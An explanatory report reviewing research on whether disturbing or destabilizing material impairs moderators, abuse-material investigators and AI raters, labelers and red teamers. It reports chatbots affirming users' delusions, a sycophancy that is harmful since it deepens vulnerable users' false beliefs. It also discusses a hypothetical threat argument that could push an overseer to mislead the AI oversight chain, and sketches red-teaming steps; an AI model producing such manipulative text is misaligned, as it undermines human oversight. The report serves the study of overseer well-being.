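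Employers that audit moderators' decisions already have much of the data needed to check whether a moderator makes more mistakes in the hour after a disturbing video than in the hour before it, on items of similar difficulty. Gauthier and colleagues suggest watching for slower reactions and reduced efficiency as signs of stress. Employers could record these too and compare them with the audit results.

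## Do investigators of child abuse material do worse work when the material distresses them?

Police investigators and forensic examiners who work on child sexual abuse cases see some of the worst material that exists, often for years. Their work can also resemble an AI rater's. Strickland, Kloess and Larkin (2023), in *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts*, interviewed people who identify abuse images every day and classify them by severity. Mistakes in this job can have serious consequences, because an examiner who passes over a file might miss the only picture that shows where a child lives.

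*Invisible workers, hidden dangers*, by Spence, DeMarco and Martellozzo, cites a conservative estimate that an investigator of child abuse material views 25,000 disturbing images in a working year. Some see far more. *A Study of Trauma and Resiliency among Forensic Examiners Investigating Child Pornography* (Mitchell Lema, O’Brien and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 500 Americans in these jobs and found that about one in six viewed at least 10,000 still images in a typical month.

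Agencies do little to screen people for this work, so investigators largely select themselves. Mitchell Lema and colleagues questioned 209 people from specialist units and their partner agencies. Only 9% said that new staff had any mental health test or screening, though 70% said that people could opt out after seeing some of the material.

### How distressed are investigators?

Most researchers have measured secondary trauma, usually called secondary traumatic stress (STS) in studies of investigators. In *Exposure to traumatic material in criminal justice analysts and investigators*, Cullen and Duran (2026) reviewed 62 studies of people who encounter other people's trauma through files, recordings and interviews. The studies include a small early one by Perez and colleagues, a comparison of American and British investigators by Bourke and Craun, and two surveys of American staff, *Crimes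 Against Caring* (Brady, 2017) and *The Hazards of Investigating Internet Crimes Against Children* (Burruss, Holt and Wall-Parker, 2018).

| Study | People | What went with more distress |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues (2010) | 28 investigators | Longer service, watching video with the sound on, no support outside work |
| Bourke and Craun (2014) | 677 in the US, 288 in the UK | More exposure to images, use of alcohol and tobacco |
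| Brady | 433 in the US | Frequent exposure, cases with young children, little support at work |
| Burruss and colleagues | 360 in the US | Exposure to material about crimes against children |
| Mitchell Lema and colleagues | 500 in the US | Violent material, little control over assignments |

The rates vary with the threshold. Brady found high STS in about one in four people. Another study in the review found some STS in more than half of 63 British detectives, but only 11% had high or severe levels. In three studies that measured PTSD, between 3.5% and 17% of staff had clinically significant symptoms. So all but a sizable minority of investigators seem to cope.

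Investigators who see more of the material don't reliably feel worse. Mitchell Lema and colleagues compared exposure to eleven kinds of content with three measures of mental health and well-being. The only significant link was a weak one between violence beyond the sexual assault itself and post-traumatic symptoms (a standardized coefficient of 0.09). With 33 comparisons, one or two would probably look significant even if content made no difference. Having little control over one's assignments was more strongly linked to the same symptoms (0.16), although distressed people may also feel less in control.

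Of the 119 people in the study with high exposure, 70 had few symptoms, while 66 of the 208 with low exposure had many. An agency therefore couldn't tell who was struggling by counting the images each person had viewed.

### What have researchers measured about the work itself?

Mitchell Lema and colleagues asked about burnout, depression, physical health, coping and what helped people stay "healthy and productive", but they list no test of accuracy, such as a check of people's classifications. The outcomes that Cullen and Duran collected from their 62 studies are all forms of distress, such as anxiety, burnout and poor sleep. They included only studies of mental health or well-being, so an audit of examiners' mistakes that didn't also measure how the examiners felt would not have qualified. Such an audit may exist, but the review contains no estimate of how many more mistakes a distressed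 investigator makes.

Spence and colleagues report high rates of sick days among investigators. *Avoiding Burnout at the Digital Forensics Coalface* (Kelty, McQueen and colleagues, 2021) describes crime scene examiners who took long periods of stress leave and often intended to quit. Absence and turnover harm an agency, but they don't show whether examiners make more mistakes while at work. Absence might cause mistakes indirectly if colleagues have to rush through the absent examiner's files.

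Kelty and colleagues also list poor concentration and poor judgment among the symptoms of STS, which can make the link between STS and bad work look better established than it is. If a questionnaire counts trouble concentrating as a symptom, people with high scores will tend to report trouble concentrating, whether or not their accuracy suffers. Kelty and colleagues warn that stressed examiners may be worse at solving problems when they analyze evidence, but they base this on research about cortisol and don't test examiners.

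Therapists get similar warnings. *Who Will Save the Savior?* states that secondary traumatic stress may cause mistakes in diagnosis and treatment planning, but the paper is about therapists' attitudes toward a style of care. The claim is plausible, but testing it would require a study that counts those mistakes.

Self-doubt is harder to interpret. One Australian study in Cullen and Duran's review lists doubting one's own or colleagues' ability as a risk factor for distress, and a Norwegian study of people who interview child victims lists fear of making mistakes. Distress may make people worse at the job, or struggling with the job may distress them. Asking investigators to rate their own performance wouldn't settle this, since an anxious person may rate good work as bad.

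Avoidance is the most plausible way that distress could make investigators less accurate. About 59% of the people Mitchell Lema and colleagues surveyed often tried not to focus on any image or video for too long, and 53% often turned the sound down or off. Someone who turns the sound down could miss a name spoken in the background. But about half often concentrated on details other than the abuse, which could make them better at noticing, say, a school badge. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without a record of what people overlooked.

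People who made the images smaller had somewhat more post-traumatic symptoms than those who didn't, probably because the images bothered them more. If so, the most distressed examiners may be working from the smallest images, and could make more mistakes even if they reason as well as anyone else.

### Do distressed professionals see less danger?

Child welfare workers have to decide whether a child is in danger. In *The influence of clinicians' previous trauma exposure* (2010), Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues had 96 of these workers in Canada take part in a scene with actors, then fill in standard risk assessment forms about the family. Workers with more traumatic experiences on the job, more stress or more post-traumatic symptoms were less likely to conclude that the child was at risk.

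A later Canadian experiment found the same pattern in assessments of suicide risk. *An Ecological Model for High-Risk Professional Decision-Making in Mental Health* (Regehr, Enosh and Bosk, 2021) describes the experiment, in which 71 social workers and social work students assessed two actors, one playing a teenager in a crisis and the other a woman with long-term depression. Participants with more post-traumatic symptoms gave both patients lower risk scores.

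If distress has the same effect on people who review AI output, they will let through more items that are dangerous. But the patients were actors, so there was no right answer to compare the scores with. Professionals are bad at predicting this kind of harm, and if they usually overestimate it, the lower scores from participants with more symptoms may have been more accurate.

The workers' past cases could also explain the pattern, even if distress has no effect. Someone who has dealt with many terrible cases may both have more symptoms and find an ordinary bad case mild by comparison, much as Levari's students became less willing to call a dot blue once blue dots were common.

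A recent upset may have the opposite effect. *Experience Effects on Risk Assessments* describes an experiment in which child protection workers rated risk higher if the "parent" had been confrontational in a simulated interview, even though the case details were the same. This isn't clearly a mistake either, because a parent's aggression might be a reasonable sign of danger. But all three experiments fit the idea that a recent upset makes people stricter and long exposure makes them more lenient. A study that combined the two kinds of distress could find no average difference even if both errors occurred.

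Deciding in groups doesn't necessarily correct the problem. Regehr, Enosh and Bosk also describe a study of 290 members of Israeli child protection committees. Individual members who had experienced verbal violence or damage to their property were less likely to judge a client high-risk. But committees whose members had together received more threats were more likely to recommend taking the child out of the home.

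### Could overwork cause both the distress and the mistakes?

A heavy caseload can both distress investigators and rush them, so even if an audit found that distressed investigators make more mistakes, overwork could be the cause.

Suppose, hypothetically, that half of an agency's investigators have light caseloads and half have heavy ones. In the light-caseload group, 20% are distressed, and everyone in that group, distressed or not, gets 2% of files wrong. In the heavy-caseload group, 50% are distressed, and everyone in that group gets 6% wrong. Across the agency, the average error rate is 4.9% among distressed investigators and 3.5% among the rest, although distress has no effect on anybody's accuracy. Comparing only investigators with the same caseload would remove the difference.

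Heavy caseloads are common in this work. When Mitchell Lema and colleagues surveyed agencies, 42% called the volume of material and cases a very big problem, and 38% said the same about a shortage of investigators.

Research on moderators shows that time pressure alone can cause mistakes. For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that these moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds. Chatterjee watched through shared screens as they picked items they could judge quickly and put off the complex ones.

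The design of the software also influenced moderators' decisions. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. In NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators*, one moderator says they "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time". As a result, some harmful posts stayed up and some innocent ones came down. Moderators could make these mistakes whether they were reviewing spam or beheadings.

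The 16 interviews are good evidence of how moderators take shortcuts, but they can't show how often the shortcuts lead to wrong decisions. The researchers write that there isn't much data yet on whether working conditions affect moderating decisions.

Overwork probably doesn't fully explain investigators' distress. *Impact of Traumatic Material on Professionals in Analytical and Secondary Investigative Roles* cites studies in which time spent with disturbing material influenced secondary traumatic stress but a heavy workload did not. It links heavy caseloads to burnout instead. Workload and exposure are hard to separate in practice, because more cases usually mean more images.

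The direction of the errors is a better clue to whether overwork and trauma affect judgment separately. Regehr, Enosh and Bosk report that among 412 Israeli health professionals, those who felt overworked tended to rate risk higher, whereas the Canadian workers with post-traumatic symptoms rated it lower. If those Canadian workers had differed from their colleagues only in being overworked, they should have rated risk higher too. The studies cover different countries and professions, so this only suggests that the effects are separate.

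The effects of trauma and overwork could also offset each other in the number of items approved. A reviewer who is both traumatized and overworked might approve about as many items as a calm colleague with a light caseload, but still approve the wrong ones.

### What about the people who left?

Nearly all of these studies, like the surveys of current moderators, exclude anyone who has already quit the work because of the material. This survivor bias could be large. Kelty and colleagues report that attrition approached 50% over three years in some Australian law enforcement agencies.

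Suppose 100 recruits join an agency like that, and distress at the material impairs the judgment of 40 of them. Within three years, 32 of those 40 leave, along with 18 of the other 60. Half of the recruits have now left, as in the Australian agencies, and only 8 of the remaining 50 are from the affected group. A study of the remaining staff would put the affected share at 16%, compared with 40% of the original recruits.

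The actual bias depends on how much distress influences who leaves, and people quit police work for many other reasons. In the survey by Mitchell Lema and colleagues, 45% of respondents had done this work for three years or less. That might reflect high turnover, or units might have been hiring to keep up with a growing number of cases.

Policies that protect staff can make the bias worse. Besides the chance to opt out early, 31% of the agencies let officers transfer later with no questions asked. This is probably good for the officers, but it removes those who transfer from any later survey of the unit. Spence and colleagues point out that many moderators have no other role to transfer to, so they have to stay or find a new employer.

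Survivor bias also makes it hard to tell whether people get used to the material. One study in Cullen and Duran's review, of five computer forensic investigators, found that their first exposure was stressful but exposure over time did them no harm. They may have adapted, or they may have stayed because the material never bothered them much. More studies in the review link long service with greater distress than with lower distress. If the most vulnerable people leave early, those who stay should be more resilient on average, so years of exposure may do more harm than comparisons with newcomers suggest.

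Longitudinal studies help only if researchers keep questioning the people who leave. Cullen and Duran found only two longitudinal studies. The longer one, *Longitudinal Examination of Secondary Traumatic Stress among Law Enforcement* (Craun, Bourke and colleagues, 2014), surveyed investigators over three years. It is one of only four studies in the review that found no link between exposure and distress.

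Old case files might be more useful than another survey for measuring accuracy. If an agency has kept them, a second examiner could recheck files that investigators classified in the months before they quit, and compare the mistakes with those of colleagues who stayed and had similar caseloads.

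## Can an idea unsettle a reader enough to spoil their answers?

Destabilizing content unsettles a reader because it might be true. An investigator can turn down the sound on a video, but once an overseer has understood an argument that a machine will punish her for her answer, she can't easily forget it. Philosophers and AI researchers have imagined several ideas that might unsettle a reader in this way. The best evidence on whether such ideas affect answers comes from people who received more ordinary bad news, such as that they have a high risk of dementia.

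### Information that harms the person who learns it

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He sorts these risks by how the information travels and by what it does. Many of his examples, such as the blueprint for a nuclear weapon, endanger other people, but the kinds in the table can harm whoever learns the information. The examples from reviewing are illustrations.

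| Hazard | What the information does to the person | What a reviewer might meet |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological reaction | Makes her sad, disappointed or otherwise upset | A convincing forecast of a disaster |
| Mindset | Changes her basic attitude for the worse | Hundreds of chats that leave her cynical about people |
| Belief-constituted value | Makes her life worse simply because she knows it | Intimate details about a friend |
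| Distraction | Draws her attention against her will | A puzzle she keeps returning to during other items |
| Biasing | Triggers or strengthens a bias | An irrelevant number that sways her estimate |
| Neuropsychological | Harms her because of how the brain is built | Flickering images that set off a seizure |
| Commitment | Makes it harder to stick to a course of action | A threat that works only because she has read it |

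Bostrom lists the first three as risks to "valuable states and activities" and the next three as risks of irrationality and error, so his headings nearly separate harm to a reviewer's well-being from harm to her accuracy. He lists the commitment hazard among his adversarial risks and explains it with blackmail. A person becomes vulnerable to blackmail only when she learns of the threat.

Bostrom's paper is a catalog of information hazards, and he says he isn't trying to determine how common or serious the harms are. It excludes false information, but a reviewer who believes a bluff may be as frightened as one who reads a real threat. Destabilizing content is therefore a broader category than information hazards.

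### A threat with a valid proof

A hypothetical about amplification trees describes a possible worst case. A researcher working on a question, or a model of him at one node, runs a powerful theorem prover to check whether his models of the world have any bad consequences. It returns a proof that unless he acts in a certain way, someone will simulate many copies of him up to this moment in his life and then torture them forever. He looks for a mistake in the reasoning and the assumptions, finds none, and complies unless he is extraordinarily brave.

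He might do so without panicking or reasoning badly. Let $c$ be the cost of complying, $H$ the harm of the punishment and $p$ the probability that refusing would bring it about. Complying looks better whenever

$$pH > c$$

If the punishment is a million times worse than complying, a probability of just over one in a million is enough to justify complying. The copies also give him a selfish reason to comply. If there are 999 of them and he can't tell whether he is one, he should think it 99.9% likely that he is a copy facing torture.

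This researcher may reason perfectly well and deliberately give wrong answers, including misleading ones to the node above, whereas a frightened reviewer gives wrong answers by mistake. The researcher could still pass an accuracy test on ordinary items.

The proof is the weakest part of the story, because a theorem prover can show only that a conclusion follows from a model of the world, not that the model is right. The researcher would still need evidence that someone able to simulate him exists and would carry out the threat. He might also refuse to let a tiny chance of enormous harm decide what he does. Philosophers call cases like this Pascal's mugging and disagree about how a reasonable person should respond.

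Another reply is that refusing is a better policy than complying, because nobody gains by threatening a person who is known to refuse. This is right if threats respond strongly enough to the policy. Suppose people known to comply receive a threat with probability $t$, and people known to refuse suffer the punishment with probability $r$. Refusing is the better policy only if

$$rH < tc$$

If the punishment is a million times worse than complying, refusing is the better policy only if refusers are punished less than a millionth as often as compliers are threatened. That might be true if the blackmailer is rational and knows the reader's policy, but not if the blackmailer sends everyone the same threat and always carries it out.

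Nobody is known to have met a convincing argument of this kind, which suggests that such arguments are at least rare among the ideas people have explored. The worry is that a tree could explore far more ideas than people have, and would need to find only one such argument. Text can change people's goals, as political manifestos have done, although a carefully chosen exemplar who expects manipulation should be harder to convert. The idea that a short string of apparent nonsense could change a reader's goals is more speculative. None of this gives an estimate of how often a real overseer would meet such a text.

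### Roko's basilisk

The best-known real example of a supposedly dangerous argument, Roko's basilisk, is much less impressive. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing rationality and AI. According to the site's wiki article, *Roko's basilisk*, he suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of punishment would encourage donations and so make a good outcome more likely. The AI would particularly target people who had thought about the argument, so reading it was supposedly dangerous. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

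Roko wasn't trying to raise money. He presented the argument as a reason never to build that kind of AI.

It depends on an unusual theory of choice. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, an agent considers only what its choice will cause. Punishing someone for not donating years ago can't cause the donation, so the AI would have no reason to punish them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory, under which an agent also considers that agents who reason alike will choose alike.

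Suppose two identical copies of a person each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that copy gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because that pays more whatever the other copy does. Yudkowsky's theory recommends cooperating, because the copies will make the same choice. Roko extended this reasoning to an AI and a person who can predict it. If she knows that the AI will punish her for not helping, its future policy influences her before the AI exists.

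Most LessWrong users rejected the argument. Yudkowsky himself gave several replies:

- **The AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat.** Once it exists, punishing people uses resources and changes nothing about the past. The alternative theories of choice complicate this reply, because they are designed to let agents keep costly promises.
- **Nobody knows enough about the AI.** Cooperation at a distance requires each side to have detailed knowledge of how the other reasons. Without that knowledge, the AI would do better to let people believe the threat and never carry it out. Yudkowsky thought that no one on Earth could set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried.
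- **A sensible agent refuses blackmail.** It can commit itself to accepting trades that benefit both sides while ignoring threats. However, nobody has fully worked out a decision theory that does this.

The point about knowledge is the strongest reply to Roko's version because it doesn't depend on which decision theory is right. It also works against the hypothetical proof, unless the researcher somehow has that detailed knowledge.

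There is little evidence that the argument harmed anyone, and Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he knew, "nobody has actually been bitten by it". Roko mentioned one person who had been worried enough to have terrible nightmares. That person later described some anxiety about this family of ideas, rather than the basilisk in particular, and said that it had faded and had never amounted to a nervous breakdown. Even so, a story that several readers had suffered breakdowns spread widely.

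Yudkowsky's reaction is better documented. He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. The ban drew attention to the argument, and in 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the argument the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Yudkowsky later said he had acted in "genuine emotional shock" that someone who believed an idea was dangerous to readers would publish it. He described yelling at Roko as foolish but defended removing the post, because he feared that some variant of the argument might work and saw no benefit to readers in knowing about it.

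The post shocked a moderator, who responded in a way he partly regretted. This is only one anecdote, and he was angry at Roko rather than frightened by the argument. But it suggests a more ordinary effect, that a reviewer may overreact to an unsettling idea even if she doesn't believe it.

### Learning about one's own future illness

Genetic testing can give healthy people frightening personal information that they can't reasonably dispute. Huntington's disease is an especially harsh example because it destroys movement and thinking, has no cure, and develops in almost everyone who inherits the full mutation and lives long enough.

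Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed 135 people in Canada for a year. The 37 who learned that their risk had gone up were no more distressed afterwards than before the test. People who remained uncertain, by choice or because the test was inconclusive, were more depressed after a year than those who received bad news. Because the researchers didn't assign people to these groups at random, the uncertain group might have been more depressed for other reasons.

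Severe reactions to predictive testing for Huntington's disease do occur. Almqvist, Bloch and colleagues (1999) gathered reports on 4,527 people worldwide who had taken the test and found that 44 of them, about 1%, had later killed themselves, attempted suicide or gone into a psychiatric hospital. All five who died by suicide already had signs of the disease.

Alzheimer's disease allows a better experiment because the common genetic risk is smaller and researchers can withhold the test result. That risk comes from the ε4 version of a gene called APOE. One copy makes dementia or milder impairment about three times as likely, and two copies make it about six times as likely.

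Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009), in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, randomly assigned 162 adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's either to learn their APOE genotype or not. They measured the participants' anxiety, depression and distress about the test over the following year.

| Average score over the year | Told their result (111 people) | Not told (51) |
|---|---|---|
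| Anxiety (0 to 63) | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Depression (0 to 60) | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Distress about the test (0 to 75) | 6.9 | 7.5 |

Carriers who learned their result averaged only 8.5 on the distress scale, compared with 4.8 for people who learned they weren't carriers. Green and colleagues considered a difference of 5 points clinically meaningful. They could rule out a difference that large between the informed carriers and the uninformed group at six months and a year, but not at six weeks.

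The participants were unusual among people who hear bad news. All of them attended a 90-minute education session and met a genetic counselor. The researchers excluded people with high anxiety or depression scores, though this ruled out only two people. Self-selection probably mattered more, since only 162 of the 301 people who took part in the first telephone interview reached the experiment. *Dementia risk communication*, a 2021 review, also warns that these motivated volunteers may not represent the public.

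Asking people directly how they feel about the news reveals more distress. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, a systematic review, includes a 2005 study of 76 people who had learned their genotype. After a month, 8 of the 27 carriers said the news made them feel depressed, compared with none of the 49 non-carriers. After ten months, 4 carriers still did. These people weren't necessarily ill, but the result suggests that a general depression questionnaire can miss distress about a particular piece of news.

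*Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, a 2022 review, describes distress after a bad APOE result as low, and similar to distress after a positive test for a mutation that makes a disease certain. If that is right, the size of the threat affects how upset people become less than one might expect.

### Do people score worse after bad news?

Researchers have also tested whether such news affects people's memory, and the first results were alarming.

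Lineweaver, Bondi and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Knowledge of APOE Genotype on Subjective and Objective Memory Performance*, tested cognitively normal older adults, some of whom had learned their genotype an average of eight months earlier. Everyone listened to two short stories and repeated as much as they could, immediately and again half an hour later, for up to 50 points each time.

| Average score | Carriers, told | Carriers, not told | Non-carriers, told | Non-carriers, not told |
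|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate recall | 22.9 | 31.9 | 25.6 | 28.4 |
| Delayed recall | 17.7 | 28.1 | 20.6 | 24.3 |
| Number of people | 23 | 23 | 30 | 38 |

Carriers who knew their genotype scored 1.1 standard deviations lower on immediate recall than carriers who didn't. The paper gives the gap on delayed recall as 0.80, but its averages and spreads imply about 1.2. The informed carriers weren't more depressed, so a mood questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

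Some of the gap probably has another cause. Most of the informed participants had accepted an offer to learn their genotype, whereas most of the others had never received an offer. Non-carriers who had heard their good news also scored 3 or 4 points lower than those who had heard nothing, though not significantly so. Subtracting that difference from the gap leaves a loss of 6 or 7 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations, which would still be a very large effect. But the uninformed carriers had the highest scores of all four groups, which may have been luck. On a test of drawing a figure from memory, the informed carriers did no worse than anyone else.

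Barber, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *APOE Genotype Knowledge and Its Impact on Cognitive Beliefs and Performance*, tried to make any harm easy to see by telling 195 older adults that the study was about how this gene affects thinking. This gave carriers who knew their genotype reason to worry about their scores. These carriers were less confident that they could control their attention, but knowing their genotype had no reliable effect on their short-term memory, working memory or memory for events.

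One hint of a temporary effect was that informed carriers did worse than uninformed ones on the working memory test when it came early in the session, and better when it came late. This came from an exploratory analysis, so it may be chance. About 90% of the informed participants had known their genotype for at least three years, long enough to get used to it.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial by Karlawish, Harkins and colleagues (2025), *The impact of knowledge of β‐amyloid PET scan result*, which scanned healthy people aged 65 to 80 for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. All had a parent, sibling or child with the disease. Of the 84 people with elevated amyloid, 41 learned their result and 43 did not.

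Six weeks later, those who knew scored 0.89 points lower (interval 0.13 to 1.65) on a combined measure of four cognitive tests. The measure adds up four standardized scores, so the average loss was about 0.22 standard deviations per test. That is about the same as the average effect of laboratory stress on working memory, and by the same rough conversion it would raise a 10% error rate to 14% or 15%. After six months the loss was 0.50 points and no longer statistically significant. Good news made no difference at either point.

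The loss was much larger among Black participants, at 2.01 points after six weeks and 1.63 after six months. Karlawish and colleagues report no impact on other participants with elevated amyloid. But the interval for the Black participants is about twice as wide as that for the whole group, which suggests there were only about 20 of them. If so, the remaining 64 people probably lost about half a point on average, too little for the trial to detect. A larger study is needed to test the difference between the groups.

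This trial is good evidence that a true and unwelcome fact can lower people's scores for weeks, but the effect may depend heavily on what the fact is about. People had learned that their memory might fail, and then took a memory test. Lineweaver and colleagues suggest that such people expect to do badly, so they try less hard or give up sooner. A rater who reads that an asteroid may hit the Earth has no similar reason to give up on the next item. The closer parallel would be a convincing argument that human reviewers can't tell good AI answers from bad ones, which could make her stop trying.

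### Reminders of death and arguments against free will

Psychologists have also run experiments with unsettling ideas that apply to everyone. According to terror management theory, people who think about their own death cling more tightly to their culture's beliefs, which give them a sense of lasting meaning. If so, a rater who has just read about death might become harsher toward an answer that criticizes her country.

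In a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues, American students wrote about either their own death or watching television, then read one essay praising the United States and another criticizing it. Students who had written about death more strongly preferred the writer who praised the country. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments on reminders of death, Burke, Martens and Faucher found a fairly large average effect (r = 0.35).

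*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 1994 experiment in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers and others worked only from the published description. Neither group reproduced the effect. Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (2020) had argued that an earlier analysis included laboratories with too few participants, and that an effect appeared in the laboratories that followed the original researchers' advice.

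The failure concerns one version of the experiment, and thinking about death may have some other effect. But the large average effect in the older literature is poor evidence, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

Research on free will went through a similar reversal. Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, had 30 students read either a passage claiming that free will is an illusion or a neutral one. The students then did arithmetic on a computer that displayed each answer unless they pressed a key, supposedly because of a fault. Those who read the passage against free will let the answer appear more often. In a second experiment, students who read similar claims overpaid themselves for a test they had marked in private.

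Later attempts to repeat the first experiment, including one in several laboratories by Buttrick and colleagues (2020), didn't find more cheating. A reliable effect would be worrying for oversight, since it would suggest that a page of philosophy can make people less honest in their work. In *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2023) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will weakened belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations, but once the researchers allowed for publication bias and small samples, they found little evidence that this changed how people behaved.

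A text can therefore change what a reader says she believes without affecting how she does her job.

These experiments are weak substitutes for testing the threat with a proof. The students already knew they would die, and a short passage about free will gave them no reason to act differently. An argument that they must give a particular answer might affect behavior more, but researchers cannot ethically make volunteers believe that someone will torture them.

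### Delusions and long chatbot conversations

Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. In one of the best-documented cases, Allan Brooks came to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who became convinced that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping little and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis, so the conversations may have been only part of the cause.

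OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages, which would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The figure can't show how many of them the chatbot had harmed, because schizophrenia alone affects roughly three people in a thousand, and many of them presumably use chatbots.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and other researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300 conversations, such as by confirming that strangers are plotting against the user. The researchers measured this potential from the text alone, so they don't know how many people ended up with false beliefs.

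These cases are the strongest evidence that words on a screen can accompany a drastic loss of judgment, but they differ from reviewing. Brooks talked with the chatbot for weeks, while a reviewer may spend minutes on a conversation before moving on to somebody else's. The chatbot responded to Brooks's own hopes and built on whatever he wrote. A reviewer reads replies addressed to another person and can't steer them toward her own fears. She also has instructions to look for mistakes, and usually has colleagues who would notice if she began to have delusions about a chatbot.

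Testers who talk to a model for hours are closer to Brooks's situation, especially if they work alone or lose sleep. Some former moderators came to doubt parts of Holocaust history, which suggests that months of reading can also have an effect without any conversation. Someone who reviews delusional transcripts every day might change her mind too slowly for anyone to notice in a single shift.

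## What disturbing content do people who test and train AI systems meet?

AI overseers meet disturbing material mainly when they label harmful text and images, rate a model's answers, do red teaming (deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful output), or read users' conversations that software has flagged. These jobs overlap with one another and with content moderation. Of the 67 moderators, labelers and red teamers whom Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed in the summer of 2023 for *AURA* (2024), 25 did more than one of these jobs. According to infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026), moderators for those platforms helped train AI without being told what their work was for.

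### Labeling harmful text and images

Developers need labeled examples to teach software to recognize harmful content, so a labeler may see little else. The best-known case became public in January 2023, when *TIME* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labeled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI. The workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while their employer, Sama, put the number at 70. Those figures work out to about two to eight minutes per passage, compared with the 10 to 30 seconds that moderators usually have. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) described AI models as still depending on underpaid workers in Africa.

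Academic projects often publish more about what their annotators saw, and they tend to limit annotators' exposure. Annotators for *STEMTOX* (2025), a project on toxic memes, received only 50 samples a day and had a daily 15-minute well-being session. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), four temporary workers spent about 20 hours a week for eight weeks rating the attitudes expressed toward people in potentially toxic texts. These limits are a poor guide to commercial labeling, where an employer may want thousands of labels within days.

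Researchers sometimes remove the worst items before annotators see them. For *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), in which annotators labeled possibly violent videos, the researchers took out clips they considered too intense. They also excluded annotators from cultures very different from Spain's, so that everyone would have a similar idea of what was too intense. Removing the clips probably spared the annotators some distress, but the researchers had to watch the worst ones themselves. Excluding some annotators also means the labels reflect a narrower range of opinion about violence.

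Labelers can also meet disturbing material on projects other than safety filters. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of teaching a model to write autopsy reports, which requires people to sort and annotate the training material.

### Rating answers

Much of what raters read is dull. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former journalist called Katya who found work through Mercor, a company that sells training data. She first wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria, and each task took several hours. Later she rated real chatbot conversations, many of which seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English.

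Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) similarly describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Expert raters like these probably see far fewer items than moderators and think much harder about each one.

Disturbing conversations can take raters by surprise. Cox found that OpenAI's contractors pick a task from a dashboard and see the user's conversation only after clicking on it. A summary of the user's earlier requests to the chatbot sometimes appears above the conversation, which may make it harder to stay detached from someone in despair. OpenAI filters the conversations first, but the filter is meant to remove personal information.

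Destabilizing conversations are probably rare in a random sample. Anthropic's researchers found that about one in 1,300 conversations with Claude had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a rater who read 50 conversations a day would see one about every five weeks. Violent or sexual material would add to that, and the rate could be quite different for other chatbots.

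### Why red teaming is different

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points out that red teamers look for much the same harms as moderators do, including graphic violence, hate speech, self-harm and child abuse. Some red teamers work for AI companies, and others are outside experts, volunteers or crowdworkers paid for short tasks on online platforms. At a hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make large language models produce harmful content.

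Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teaming carries its own psychological risks because the worker plays a part and helps create the harmful output. They call this "interactional labor". A red teamer repeats roughly these steps:

1. She takes on the role of a malicious user, such as a white supremacist.
2. She imagines what harm that person could do with the model.
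3. She talks to the model in that role until it produces something harmful.
4. She records what it produced, how she got it to do so and how harmful the result could be.

Playing the role can take research. One worker told Zhang and colleagues they had read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language. Zhang and colleagues also found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another worker liked having a list of ready-made prompts because it let them think, "okay, I didn't come up with this".

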